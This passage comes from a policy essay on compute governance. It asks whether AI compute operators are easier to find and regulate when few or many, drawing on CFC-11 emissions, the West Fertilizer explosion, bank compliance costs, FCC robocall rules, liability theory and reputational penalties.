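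The unreported supply may have come from only a few producers. One illegal plant in Shandong made about 1,100 tons in less than a year before the authorities closed it in 2012, and roughly 20 to 80 plants of that size could have made all of it. A regulator could supervise 80 plants, but it would have to find them first.

Chinese officials and scientists disputed the estimates. Hu Jianxin of Peking University asked who could be buying so much CFC-11. If only a tenth of it escapes while companies make and use the foam, 7,000 tons of emissions imply 70,000 tons of use, more than China's quota for the main legal alternative. But according to industry estimates in the 2021 paper, 4 to 10% escapes during production and 17 to 50% during foam blowing. At those rates, the same emissions would require only about 13,000 to 35,000 tons of CFC-11.

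### How emissions fell again

The increase was over by 2019. The global figures below are from Montzka and colleagues' 2021 paper, which slightly revised their earlier estimates. The figures for eastern China are from *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021).

| Period | Global emissions (tons a year) | Eastern China (tons a year) |
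|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 | 7,200 |
| After the rise | 69,000 (2014–2018) | about 15,000 (2014–2017) |
| 2019 | 52,000 | 5,000 |

Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tons, or 26%, between 2018 and 2019. Montzka and colleagues attribute this mainly to tougher enforcement in China and elsewhere. Inspectors found only a small part of the production, so a crackdown can apparently deter firms that officials never identify.

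Controls on ingredients may also have helped. In January 2018 China tightened its rules on carbon tetrachloride, a raw material for CFC-11. Park and colleagues found that eastern China's emissions of carbon tetrachloride fell one to two years before its emissions of CFC-11, which suggests that CFC-11 production was declining in 2017 and 2018. Some of that decline probably came before the new rules.

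Scientists never located the source of much of the remaining global increase, because monitoring stations are few and unevenly spread, according to the UNEP ozone secretariat, which administers the treaty. The treaty's members have since moved to expand monitoring, the University of Bristol reported.

The episode supports the view that small operators are hard to find, but the comparison with DuPont isn't a fair test of size, because making CFCs was legal when DuPont did it and illegal when the Shandong plants did. A large company with a banned product would also have had a reason to hide it, although hiding it would have been harder. The delay in detection is better evidence. Emissions began to rise around 2013 and scientists published their findings in 2018, even though CFC-11 from any factory eventually mixes into air that they can sample. An unreported AI training run leaves no comparable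 trace.

### West Fertilizer

A legal business that isn't hiding can also be missing from a regulator's list. On April 17, 2013, a fire at the West Fertilizer Company, a small farm supplier in the town of West, Texas, set off about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, and injured more than 260. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, published its final report in 2016.

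The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which enforces workplace safety, had last inspected West Fertilizer's site in 1985. The Department of Homeland Security ran a programme to keep dangerous chemicals away from terrorists, which required companies to declare any they held above a set amount. West Fertilizer had not declared its chemicals, and the department did not know about the site. The Environmental Protection Agency knew about the company because it also stored ammonia, but the agency's accident-prevention rule did not cover ammonium nitrate.

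Yet the company had told the state of Texas that it held up to 270 tons of ammonium nitrate. Another government office did not have this information, and nobody had compared the two offices' records. In August 2013 President Obama ordered federal agencies to share their data on chemical sites.

A large chemical company would probably have had staff whose job was to file the missing declaration. But one accident can't show how often small firms fail to file, and the gap in the Environmental Protection Agency's rule would have applied to a plant of any size.

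### Large chemical plants have more accidents

Being easy to find does not make a plant safe. *The Role of Hazardousness and Regulatory Practice in the Accidental Release of Chemicals at U.S. Industrial Facilities* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and Lowe, 2003) examines the accident histories that about 15,000 sites filed with the Environmental Protection Agency. Sites with more employees or more hazardous chemicals were more likely to report accidents and injuries.

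This is partly to be expected, since a large plant has more equipment that can fail and more workers who can get hurt. To compare a concentrated industry with a fragmented one, a regulator needs to know how quickly accidents increase with plant size. If a plant with ten times the chemicals of a small one has three times as many accidents, ten small plants would together have more than three times as many as the large one. If the large plant has 20 times as many accidents as a small one, the ten small plants would together have half as many as the large one. Severity also matters, because a large stock can do more damage in a single accident.

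The study also relied on companies' own reports. A small site that never filed was missing from the data, and one that filed could have left out its accidents. Large firms may underreport less often because they have staff for the paperwork and more outsiders watching them, so the real difference between large and small sites could be smaller than reported.

When compute is concentrated in a few large sites, regulators can find them more easily, but more is at stake at each one. Thieves who broke into a hyperscaler's largest site, for example, might reach several developers' model weights at once.

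### What gives away a large data centre

Electricity use is the hardest thing for an operator to conceal. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers, networking and cooling. The table converts this into the number of homes that would use the same power, based on the ratio behind Epoch AI's comparison for OpenAI.

| H100 chips at one site | Power | American homes using as much |
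|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 1,100 |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 11,000 |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 110,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,400 megawatts | 1.1 million |

An electricity company has to plan years ahead for a customer that needs 140 megawatts, and may need new lines or power stations. A 14-megawatt data centre still stands out locally, though a factory can use as much. A 1.4-megawatt data centre uses about as much as a large office building. Electricity demand therefore becomes less useful for finding operators as it falls from 10 megawatts to 1, or from several thousand H100s to several hundred. Newer chips do more work per watt, so each generation increases the amount of compute an operator can run without standing out.

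Governments have set their own thresholds across this range. A 2025 Texas law sets special grid-connection rules for sites of 75 megawatts or more, enough to power about 54,000 H100s. In October 2025 the US energy secretary asked the federal electricity regulator to consider rules for connections above 20 megawatts, or about 14,000 H100s. The European Union requires a data centre to report its energy use every year if its computing equipment can draw 500 kilowatts, or around 400 H100s. These rules deal with electricity and don't require operators to say what the chips are for.

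A large site usually needs local approval for its buildings and an air-quality permit for its backup generators. The number of generators gives a rough idea of how much power the site will use. The applicant is often a company set up for that one project, so these records may not name the operator or its tenant.

Satellite images show construction, electrical substations and outdoor cooling equipment. Epoch AI counts and measures the cooling units to estimate a site's power, then checks the result against permits and company announcements. This works well for a campus that covers hundreds of acres but badly for a few rows of servers inside an ordinary building. The images also don't show who is renting the chips or what they are computing.

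Chip sales records help identify smaller operators because so few companies make AI chips. Nvidia's records include buyers too small to identify by satellite. But many chips pass through server makers and distributors, and the final user may differ from the buyer, as US officials suspected in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Sales records also don't show where a chip goes after the sale.

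Regulators can use these signals to find operators even when there are hundreds of them. Google's holdings imply a world total of around 20 million H100-equivalents. If 500 operators held equal shares, each would have 40,000. That many H100s at one site would draw 56 megawatts, which is hard to miss. If 20,000 operators held equal shares, each would have 1,000, and its site would look like an office building. Any fragmentation therefore adds to the work of supervision, but operators become difficult to find only when their sites are small.

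Missing some small operators matters less for training frontier models than for other uses of compute. A developer that needs 100,000 chips working together would have trouble hiding the site from regulators. A small operator could still run a finished model, including a stolen one, for many users.

### How complete the public lists are

Public inventories of data centres are far from complete. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) used public sources to compile data on 500 AI computing clusters, which it estimated made up 10 to 20% of the world's capacity. Epoch AI's satellite-based list of frontier data centres launched in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held an estimated 15% of the compute that chipmakers had delivered.

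Researchers know more about who owns the chips than where they are. But Epoch AI could not fully break down a quarter of the world's compute capacity by owner. That quarter is the closest parallel in compute to the unexplained CFC-11 in the air, because sales figures show that the chips exist but not who runs all of them.

The legal duty to report hasn't produced a full list in Europe either. Fewer than half of the data centres that the EU expected to report their energy use did so in the first round. The new reporting system may be as much at fault as the operators, but a regulator that relied on those reports would have missed hundreds of sites.

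A government could compile a better list than the public ones because it can demand records that researchers never see. It could also require operators to register, as the United States does with phone providers. But a register relies on firms to sign up, as the Homeland Security programme did before the explosion in West, so officials would need to check it against other records. Electricity companies know who their large customers are, and chip sellers know who bought from them. Comparing their records with the register would probably reveal most operators with sites above 10 megawatts.

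## Compliance costs and exemptions for small firms

Once a regulator has found every operator, it still needs each one to comply, and compliance usually costs small firms more relative to their size. Suppose every operator must run a compliance programme that costs $5 million a year. That is 0.01% of revenue for an operator with $50 billion in revenue, and 10% for one with $50 million. If both would otherwise earn a 10% profit margin, the programme would use up 0.1% of the large operator's profit and all of the small one's.

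The $5 million is a fixed compliance cost, meaning that it does not grow with the size of the firm. Most programmes also have costs that do grow, such as checking each new customer. If the fixed cost is F and the rest is a share v of revenue R, compliance costs the firm a share F/R + v of its revenue. F/R is close to zero for a very large firm, but it can be most of that share for a small one.

A small firm therefore gains more by not fully complying with the rule, and lawmakers have more reason to exempt it. Either way, some firms in a fragmented market don't follow the rule.

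### What banks spend on compliance

Some of the best measurements of compliance costs come from American banks. *Scale Matters* (Dahl, Meyer and Neely, 2016) used a national survey of community banks, which are small local lenders. Banks with less than $100 million in assets spent an average of 8.7% of their running costs, excluding interest, on compliance, while those with $1 billion to $10 billion spent 2.9%.

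This gap is much narrower than the one in the $5 million example. Suppose, for illustration, that the larger banks were 30 times the size of the smaller ones. With running costs in place of revenue, the formula gives a fixed part equal to about 6% of a small bank's running costs, and a part that grows with the bank, equal to about 2.7% of any bank's running costs. Roughly two-thirds of the small bank's compliance bill would be fixed, but less than a tenth of the larger bank's.

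The bankers estimated these costs themselves and had reason to estimate high because they wanted lighter rules. The survey also left out banks with more than $10 billion in assets. *Quantifying the Costs of Additional Regulation on Community Banks* (Feldman, Heinecke and Schmidt, 2013) instead calculated how hiring extra staff would affect profits. Two more employees per bank would make an additional third of banks with less than $50 million in assets unprofitable.

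However, compliance does not always cost small firms the most relative to their size. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi and Zhang, 2022) uses data on employees' occupations to estimate the share of each workplace's wage bill spent on compliance. The share averaged 1.34%, rising with size up to about 500 employees and then falling. It was low at the smallest workplaces probably partly because many American rules exempt small firms.

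### What an exemption invites

An exemption spares small firms the fixed cost of compliance and officials the work of supervising them. It also gives firms a reason to stay small. Many French labour laws begin to apply when a company has 50 employees, and *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found that far more French firms had 49 employees than 50.

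Customers may also respond, since someone who wants to avoid a rule can move their business to an exempt firm without that firm changing at all. This matters more for compute, where the main worry is what a customer might do with the chips. American phone companies are a good test of this, because their regulator exempted small ones from a rule meant to stop fraudulent customers.

### Robocalls and the two-year extension

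A robocall is an automated call, usually with a recorded message. Many are legal, such as a school's snow closure notice. Fraudsters also use them, and often fake the displayed number so that the call seems to come from a neighbour or a bank.

STIR/SHAKEN is a set of technical standards for checking the number shown on caller ID. The phone company that puts a call onto the network attaches a digital signature and a grade for how much it knows about the caller. An A means the company knows the customer and has confirmed that the customer may use the number. A B means it knows the customer but can't confirm the number, and a C means it can confirm only where the call entered its network. The company receiving the call verifies the signature and can then label or block a suspicious call. The signature also helps investigators trace an illegal call back to the company that let it in. But it doesn't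 prove that the caller is honest, since a fraudster who rents a real number can qualify for an A.

In March 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, told phone companies to adopt the call authentication system by June 30, 2021. That September it gave companies with 100,000 lines or fewer two extra years. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2021) explains that the system cost small companies a lot relative to their revenue, few suppliers sold it, and its price would probably fall. Small companies also served few of the country's subscribers, so the FCC expected the delay to do little harm. In the meantime, these companies had to run their own programmes to keep illegal calls off their networks.

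The argument about subscribers did not account for how many calls one line can make. USTelecom, an industry association, suggested denying the extension to any company that placed more than 500 calls a day from a single line. At that rate, a company with 1,000 lines could place half a million calls a day. The FCC acknowledged the problem but said it could not find a reliable criterion in the time available.

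Eight months later the FCC proposed cutting the extension for some small companies. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices consumer fraud, had sent warning letters to 19 internet phone companies about illegal robocalls. Sixteen of them had reported their revenue to the FCC, and the average was $3.4 million. A company with that revenue and 100,000 subscribers would collect $2.83 a month from each, which the FCC thought unrealistically low, so most of the 16 were probably under the 100,000-subscriber limit.

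The FCC also relied on figures from Transaction Network Services, which sells call-screening technology. The final rule, *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (Federal Register, 2022), cites the company's finding that the six largest carriers originated 11% of high-risk calls in 2019, 6% in 2020 and only 4% in the first half of 2021. "High-risk" calls are those likely to cost people money or expose them to identity theft.

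The 4% is small compared with the six carriers' share of all calls, which the same company put at almost 75% in data that ran to the end of 2018. If that share still held in 2021, a call from any other carrier was about 70 times as likely to be high-risk as a call from one of the six. This comparison overstates the evidence about small companies, because the other carriers include medium-sized ones with far more than 100,000 lines.

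Transaction Network Services thought the extension had probably increased unwanted internet calls. But the extension made no legal difference before the large carriers' deadline of June 30, 2021, and the 4% figure covers the six months up to that date. Some large carriers had adopted the system early, which may have driven robocallers elsewhere. Smaller networks already had most of the problem calls in 2018, though, when 87% came from outside the largest carriers. The extension left that existing problem alone when large carriers had to act.

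### Size or ownership of the network

In December 2021 the FCC moved the deadline up to June 30, 2022 for small companies without a network of their own. It defined these as companies whose phone service runs only over connections that customers buy from someone else, such as internet calling services that use the customer's broadband. Small companies that also sold the connection, such as rural telephone companies, kept the full extension to June 2023. If any small company ignored a warning about illegal calls, the FCC could also require it to adopt the system within 90 days.

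The FCC had thus concluded that size alone was not the cause. USTelecom, which set up the group that traces illegal calls, reported that traces seldom ended at a company with its own network, whether large or small. Of seven internet phone companies that had received official warnings and filed the relevant data, six had no network of their own. A rural phone company has usually paid for lines in one area and knows its customers, while a company that needs only software and a wholesale contract can set up anywhere and earn its revenue from callers who want to place millions of calls.

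The evidence is weaker than the FCC's confidence suggests. Seven companies is a small sample, and several of the associations that blamed companies without networks represented companies with networks. But nobody who responded to the FCC offered evidence for the opposite conclusion.

The FCC's adoption data also undermine the original argument about cost. Of the 328 companies in its records that sold internet calling but not the internet connection, 32% had fully adopted the system and 21% had partly adopted it. Of the other 1,440 companies in the comparison, 12% had adopted it fully and 21% partly. The first group was more likely to carry illegal calls but had less trouble installing the system, probably because its equipment was newer and ran on software. The extra time was based on company size, so it also went to companies that mostly didn't need it.

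The FCC based the test on ownership of the connection, which was harder to fake than call volume and which companies already reported. It rejected a limit on the number of calls because fraudsters could stay just below it. Consumer groups objected that the ownership test would also catch honest companies. The FCC accepted this because it could apply the rule without investigating each firm.

Size also matters because starting a small internet phone company takes little money, so its owners can abandon it when officials pursue them. Few people would build a rural telephone network with the intention of abandoning it.

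### A register with 11,000 entries

Ending the extensions got more calls signed, but many of the signatures were misleading. The FCC's May 2026 proposal, *Call Authentication Trust Anchor*, cites an analysis of the ten companies thought to originate the most robocalls. These companies had signed 89.4% of their calls with an A. Phone companies earn more when they carry more calls, so one that depends on robocallers for revenue has little reason to give their calls a low grade.

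The same document cites an analysis by the conferencing company ZipDX, in which 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls examined and 45 accounted for 90%. The FCC's register listed 10,872 phone companies in April 2026, so those 45 would be about 0.4% of them. An agency could supervise 45 companies closely, but this is difficult for the FCC because the companies responsible for most of the calls change over time.

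The register, called the Robocall Mitigation Database, opened in April 2021. Every phone company must file an entry describing how it keeps illegal calls off its network, and other companies may accept calls directly only from those listed. Removal therefore cuts a company off from the American phone network. The FCC removed 185 entries on August 6, 2025 and another 1,203 on August 25. It cut off eight more companies in November 2026 for ignoring requests to help trace illegal calls, and by then it had removed more than 1,400 since January 2025 (Keith 2026, *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*).

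Even so, the register had more than 11,000 entries in July 2026 and was still growing. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) describes how removed companies get back on the register. One Owl Telecom, for example, shared staff, internet addresses and customers with two companies that had already received orders to stop. The FCC also suspects that some people file entries for companies that do not yet operate, to have a spare name ready when they lose the current one.

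Checking the entries takes analysts and lawyers. Staff often find plans with almost no information in them, and some companies upload documents that software can't search, perhaps on purpose. The FCC has approved a $100 filing fee, but it had not taken effect as of July 2026. The money will go to the Treasury unless Congress decides otherwise.

The July proposals would let staff hold back a suspicious entry before it appears and search for names, addresses and phone numbers that match those of removed companies. The FCC also asked whether to ban the people behind a removed company, either temporarily or permanently. It also asked whether to require a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay if the company owes a penalty, which a fraudster would need to get again for each new company.

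An honest start-up would also have to provide the letter. The FCC raised the possibility of waiving it for companies that have operated for three years, which would put the whole cost on newcomers. When a market is cheap to enter, a regulator's main way to keep out firms it has removed is to make entry more expensive, which also tends to reduce the number of small firms.

Two other proposals from 2026 would turn general duties into detailed ones. Phone companies already have to know their customers, but the FCC has let them decide how. Under an April 30 proposal, they would have to collect a customer's name, physical address and other details before starting service, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes to Clarify and Expand Know-Your-Customer Obligations for Voice Providers* (2026) explains. They would also have to verify the information, recheck it when something looked wrong and keep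 it for four years after the customer left, according to DLA Piper's *FCC seeks more prescriptive "know your customer" obligations for originating providers* (2026).

The May proposal applies to "upstream providers", the phone companies from which another company accepts calls. Before accepting any, a company would have to do the following:

- collect the other company's registration papers, bank details, a real street address and the names of everyone who owns 10% or more of it
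- check its entry in the register and its record of enforcement actions
- speak to one of its owners or managers, and look for signs of a sham, such as stock photographs of supposed staff

It would then have to monitor the calls and cut off the other company if the evidence pointed to illegal traffic. The suggested starting penalty for failing to meet these duties is $2,500 a call.

The FCC thought it reasonable to demand more thorough checks on phone companies than on ordinary customers because there are far fewer companies to check. The United States has about 11,000 phone companies and 471 million phone connections. The case for regulating compute operators uses the same reasoning.

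Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones* reports that in November 2026 the FCC also adopted rules requiring internet phone companies to provide new national-security certifications before they get direct access to American numbers. Some companies oppose the wider trend. The CommLaw Group's *FCC Robocall Proceeding* summarizes the group's argument on behalf of a coalition of phone companies that mandatory identity data and location sharing would be costly, erode privacy and hurt small providers most.

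### Know-your-customer checks by compute operators

A know-your-customer rule requires a firm to establish who its customers are before and while serving them. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed one for companies that rent out AI chips. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed rules that would have required American cloud companies and their resellers to identify foreign customers and collect their names, addresses, means of payment, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses.

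Much of the cost would be fixed. Whether it has five customers or 50,000, an operator has to write procedures, buy screening software and access to records of company ownership, secure the documents it collects and employ somebody to run it all. The work of checking customers, following up on warning signs and repeating the checks grows with the number of customers.

The table shows what the $5 million programme would cost if operators split the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents equally and rented out every chip all year at $2 an hour. The $2 price is a round figure chosen for illustration.

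| Number of operators | H100-equivalents each | Yearly revenue each | Programme as share of revenue | Cost to all operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 million | $70 billion | 0.007% | $25 million |
| 500 | 40,000 | $700 million | 0.7% | $2.5 billion |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | $17.5 million | 29% | $100 billion |

With 500 operators, the industry would pay 100 times as much for compliance as with five, but each operator could still afford it. The cost becomes prohibitive only for operators with about a thousand chips. Their sites look like office buildings, so the operators a regulator would be under most pressure to exempt would also be the hardest to find. In practice, a firm that small would probably run a cheaper compliance programme, as small banks do.

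Large cloud providers already have much of what they would need to comply. They ask new customers for a name, address, phone number and payment method, and screen them against sanctions lists. They also limit how many AI chips a new account can rent until it asks for more, and they could check the customer more closely at that point. They may not know who ultimately owns a customer or whether it is renting on behalf of someone else, but the November 2026 rule on remote access gives them a reason to find out.

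A neocloud with one large tenant can identify its customer even more easily, because it negotiated a contract worth billions of dollars with that tenant and its lenders probably studied the tenant's finances before they paid for the chips. The rural phone companies made a similar argument to the FCC, that having few customers makes it easy to know them. A reseller, which rents chips from a cloud and rents them out in smaller amounts, is the closest match to a phone company without a network. It can start with little money and close without losing any equipment, and it stands between the operator and the person using the chips. A small-firm exemption that covered resellers would repeat the FCC's mistake.

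Small compute operators are only partly like small phone companies. A robocaller can spread calls over dozens of phone companies with no loss of quality, but a developer can't split a frontier training run across operators nearly as easily. Someone running a stolen model could split that work, so the comparison fits better in that case.

### Sharing the fixed cost

Small operators could share the fixed cost by buying customer checks from a specialist. The FCC already allows a phone company to hire someone else to sign its calls if the phone company decides which grade each call gets and the signature uses the phone company's own certificate. The phone company therefore can't blame the contractor for a false A grade. A compute operator could similarly pay a service to verify a customer's identity and ownership while remaining responsible for the decision to rent.

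This would help most with software and databases, where one purchase can serve hundreds of operators. It would help less with judging whether a customer's use of the chips fits its stated business, because the operator has the usage data. An operator that wants to keep a dubious customer could look for a lenient service, and the service would have a reason to oblige, since the operator pays its fees. A regulator could deal with this by supervising the services, which would be far fewer than the operators.

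Sharing a compliance service doesn't always save money. Singapore's central bank and a group of large banks dropped a plan for a shared know-your-customer service in 2018 because it would have cost more than they expected. Automation should cut the cost of each customer check for firms of any size, and the FCC is considering legal protection for phone companies that use effective AI or other automated systems for these checks.

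Governments can also pay part of the bill, as the United States did when it reimbursed small phone companies for replacing Huawei equipment.

### Whether the rules themselves drive out small firms

If compliance costs burden small firms most, detailed rules could concentrate the market, which would make the rules easier to enforce. The best-studied case is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has restricted what companies may do with personal data since May 25, 2018 and applies to small firms with only minor exemptions.

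Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 popular websites and their outside suppliers of services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. Concentration among the suppliers rose by 17% on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' market shares. Google and Facebook gained relative to their smaller rivals.

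By the end of 2018 websites were using as many suppliers as before, and overall concentration had fallen back. The increase lasted only among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely. Websites' caution, as well as suppliers' costs, probably contributed to the initial rise. A website could be liable for what its suppliers did with visitors' data, so it had a reason to drop small, unfamiliar ones. AI developers might likewise prefer a large cloud provider if they doubted that a neocloud could keep its licence.

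Two other studies found heavier losses among small firms. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the GDPR led about a third of the apps in Google's store to leave and halved the number of new ones. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) found that profits fell by about 8% at companies that served the European market. Profits fell almost twice as much at small technology companies, while the largest ones showed no significant effect.

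The objection is partly right, because rules with high fixed costs hurt small firms and discourage new ones from starting. But the GDPR's effect on concentration was modest and mostly temporary, even though it covered nearly every business that handles personal data.

Compliance costs matter less to large compute operators than to app developers. One person can write an app, so a legal bill of a few thousand dollars may be enough to stop the project. An operator buying 40,000 H100s at $25,000 each would spend $1 billion before paying for buildings or electricity. Compliance costs of 0.7% of revenue would rarely put such a company out of business, and its borrowing costs would matter far more.

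Operators with a thousand chips are more like the app developers, and a badly designed rule could put many of these operators out of business. Egan and Heim proposed requiring the checks only for customers who rent enough compute to train a frontier model. A small operator with no such customer would have little to do beyond tracking how much compute each customer used. Because the threshold would apply to the customer and not the operator, a developer could not avoid the check by moving to a smaller operator. It could still try to stay below the threshold by splitting its work among several operators. Someone would have to compare the operators' records to catch this.

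## What an operator stands to lose

An operator that can afford to follow a rule may still find it cheaper to break it. Its choice depends partly on what it would lose if the violation harmed someone or was discovered. Supporters of a concentrated market argue that large companies have more money for a court or regulator to take and a more valuable reputation to protect.

### Firms too poor to pay for the harm they cause

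A firm is "judgment-proof" if its assets are smaller than the harm it could cause, so that liability cannot fully deter it. As Shavell (1986) pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, someone with assets of $30,000 has no more reason to fear a $100,000 liability than a $30,000 one. If p is the chance of an accident, h is the harm and y is the firm's assets, the firm expects to pay

p × min(y, h)

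where "min" means the smaller of the two amounts. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds the cost of taking care, x, which lowers the chance of an accident. The firm picks the x that makes x + p(x) × min(y, h) as small as possible. For society as a whole, the best x is the one that minimizes x + p(x) × h. The two differ whenever y is less than h, and the firm then takes too little care.

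Suppose an operator could cause $1 billion of harm by letting thieves copy a model, and that a $5 million precaution would cut the chance of such a theft from 2% to 1%. The precaution prevents an expected $10 million of harm, so it is worth its price. The table shows how much of that $10 million the operator itself would save.

| Operator's assets | Expected payment without the precaution | Expected payment with it | Saving |
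|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $2 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| $500 million | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| $1 billion or more | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million |

Only operators with more than $500 million in assets take the precaution. Poorer operators are also too willing to take on risky business. One with $100 million that skipped the precaution would accept a contract that earned it $3 million and created $20 million of expected harm, because it would expect to pay only $2 million of that.

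These figures assume strict liability, under which the operator pays for any harm it causes. The problem is milder if the operator pays only when it has been careless, because taking the precaution then removes its whole liability. That would save the $100 million operator $2 million and the $500 million operator $10 million. The break-even point falls to $250 million, but the poorest operator still doesn't take the precaution.

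Splitting a large operator into small ones makes this worse only if each small one could still do great harm. If a company with a hundredth of the chips had a hundredth of the chance of causing the $1 billion loss, the precaution would prevent only $100,000 of expected harm at that company and would not be worth $5 million to anyone. Some risks may shrink roughly in proportion to an operator's chips, but a frontier model stolen from a small operator is as dangerous as one stolen from a large operator.

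At the other extreme, a catastrophe that cost $10 trillion would bankrupt any company, so every operator is judgment-proof for harm on that scale. Hyperscalers differ from neoclouds only in how much of the damages they could pay.

### Moving the danger into small companies

A large company can protect its assets by having someone else do the dangerous work. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied this in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, focusing on hazards that cause disease long after workers are exposed. A manufacturer might stop doing a hazardous task itself and buy the product from a small corporation. By the time workers fell ill, that corporation might have closed or have too little money to compensate them.

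Economists Ringleb and Wiggins tested the idea with a regression on the entry of small firms into American industries between 1967 and 1980. Liability rules changed in the early 1970s, giving companies a stronger reason to divest hazardous work. The economists' regression linked the change to a substantial shift in how fast small corporations entered risky sectors. But small firms enter industries for many reasons, and a count of new firms doesn't show that large companies had handed them dangerous tasks.

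Later evidence supports part of the argument. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compared accidental releases of pollution across American states, which adopted strict liability for polluters at different times. It found that strict liability made releases rarer and less severe, after accounting for the possibility that states with more releases were more likely to adopt it. The effect varied with firm size. Small firms may have specialized in riskier processes because they were partly sheltered from liability, but there were not necessarily more small firms.

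Large cloud companies already rent capacity from neoclouds, probably because they are short of chips and power. A law that made operators liable for their tenants' conduct would give these large companies another reason to leave the riskiest tenants to smaller ones. A large company could also put a data centre in a subsidiary with few assets of its own. Courts would then decide whether victims could reach the parent company's money.

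### Share prices after misconduct

Bad publicity can cost a company more than a fine does. Economists measure this loss by the change in the company's share price when the news comes out. They estimate how much the shares would have moved with the market that day and attribute the rest of the change to the news. If the company loses more market value than it has to pay in fines and compensation, they call the difference reputational loss.

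In most countries news of a case leaks out over months, which makes the loss hard to measure. British financial regulators used to say nothing until they had finished a case and set the penalty. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) used this to measure the loss in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*. They started with all 341 cases announced between January 2001 and January 2011, dropped those that involved individuals or unlisted companies, and removed any with leaks, unclear penalties or other news at the same time, which left 40. The figures below are percentages of the company's market value.

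| Who the misconduct harmed | Cases | Change in share price | Fine and compensation | Reputational loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers or investors | 26 | −2.62% | 0.31% | 2.31% |
| Outsiders | 14 | +0.24% | 0.19% | None |
| All | 40 | −1.68% | 0.27% | 1.41% |

The average reputational loss was about nine times the average fine, or about five times the fine and compensation combined. All of this loss came from cases where a company had wronged people it did business with, for example by selling them unsuitable products. When the victims were outsiders, the share price rose slightly, but too little to distinguish from chance.

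A company that has to stop a profitable practice also loses the future profits from it, which might explain the fall. Armour and colleagues checked this by separating practices that clearly made money from those that did not, such as careless handling of customers' data. The losses were no larger for the profitable ones.

The estimates imply that a company ten times the size of another would lose about 0.9 percentage points less of its value, perhaps because investors already knew more about the larger one. This result is weak and disappears in some versions of the analysis. A large company still loses more money in total, but its managers may care more about the percentage.

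Environmental violations seem to cause little reputational loss. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental laws lost only about as much value as their legal penalties, and that companies with larger penalties lost more. The study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with fines on record for 148 of them, according to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis with the same result and also found no significant reputational loss in more recent cases.

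Customers react differently depending on whether the misconduct could harm them. Customers of a bank that has cheated others may be the next victims, so they leave or ask for better terms. Someone who buys paint from a company that polluted a river gets the same paint as before, so the company pays for the pollution only if a court or regulator makes it pay. In an article for the economics site VoxEU, Armour and colleagues concluded that regulators should impose much larger penalties when the victims are outsiders.

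Large companies do not seem to receive lighter penalties in environmental cases. An earlier working paper, *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999), found no significant relationship between a company's size and its legal penalty. Some large banks, however, have escaped prosecution for other offences.

### When a tenant harms outsiders

A compute operator can fail in both ways. If it lets thieves steal a customer's model weights, other AI developers will wonder whether their own models are safe there. The British figures suggest that the operator could then lose far more in business than it would pay in any fine.

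If a tenant uses the chips to run cyberattacks or to train a dangerous model without reporting it, the victims are outsiders. The closest British cases are four in which a financial company broke rules meant to stop its clients from laundering money. Like an operator that doesn't check its tenants, these companies failed to guard against misuse by their customers. All four cases are among the 14 with no measurable reputational loss. Some customers may even prefer an operator that asks few questions.

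Concern for its reputation therefore gives an operator a strong reason to secure customers' models, one of the four jobs that Heim and colleagues proposed for operators. It gives the operator much less reason to do the other three (keeping records, verifying customers' statements and refusing service), which protect the public from the operator's own customers.

A company with a famous name and thousands of engineers may also face pressure from customers and employees who object to what a tenant is doing to others, even if it doesn't affect them. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance agency, was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Some Microsoft employees had been protesting against the company's work for Israel's military for more than a year, and later that month protesters occupied the office of Microsoft's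 president, Brad Smith. The company fired several of the employees involved. But it also hired outside lawyers to investigate, and on September 25 it announced that it had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

Microsoft made this decision using its own business records, without looking at the customer's data, so an operator can act on the kind of information it already has. However, journalists discovered the problem, and Microsoft took seven weeks to act on their report. By then, the Guardian reported, the unit had moved the data and was planning to use Amazon's cloud. The pressure on Microsoft also depended on the customer and the conflict already having the world's attention. An unreported training run by an obscure start-up would probably not create similar pressure.

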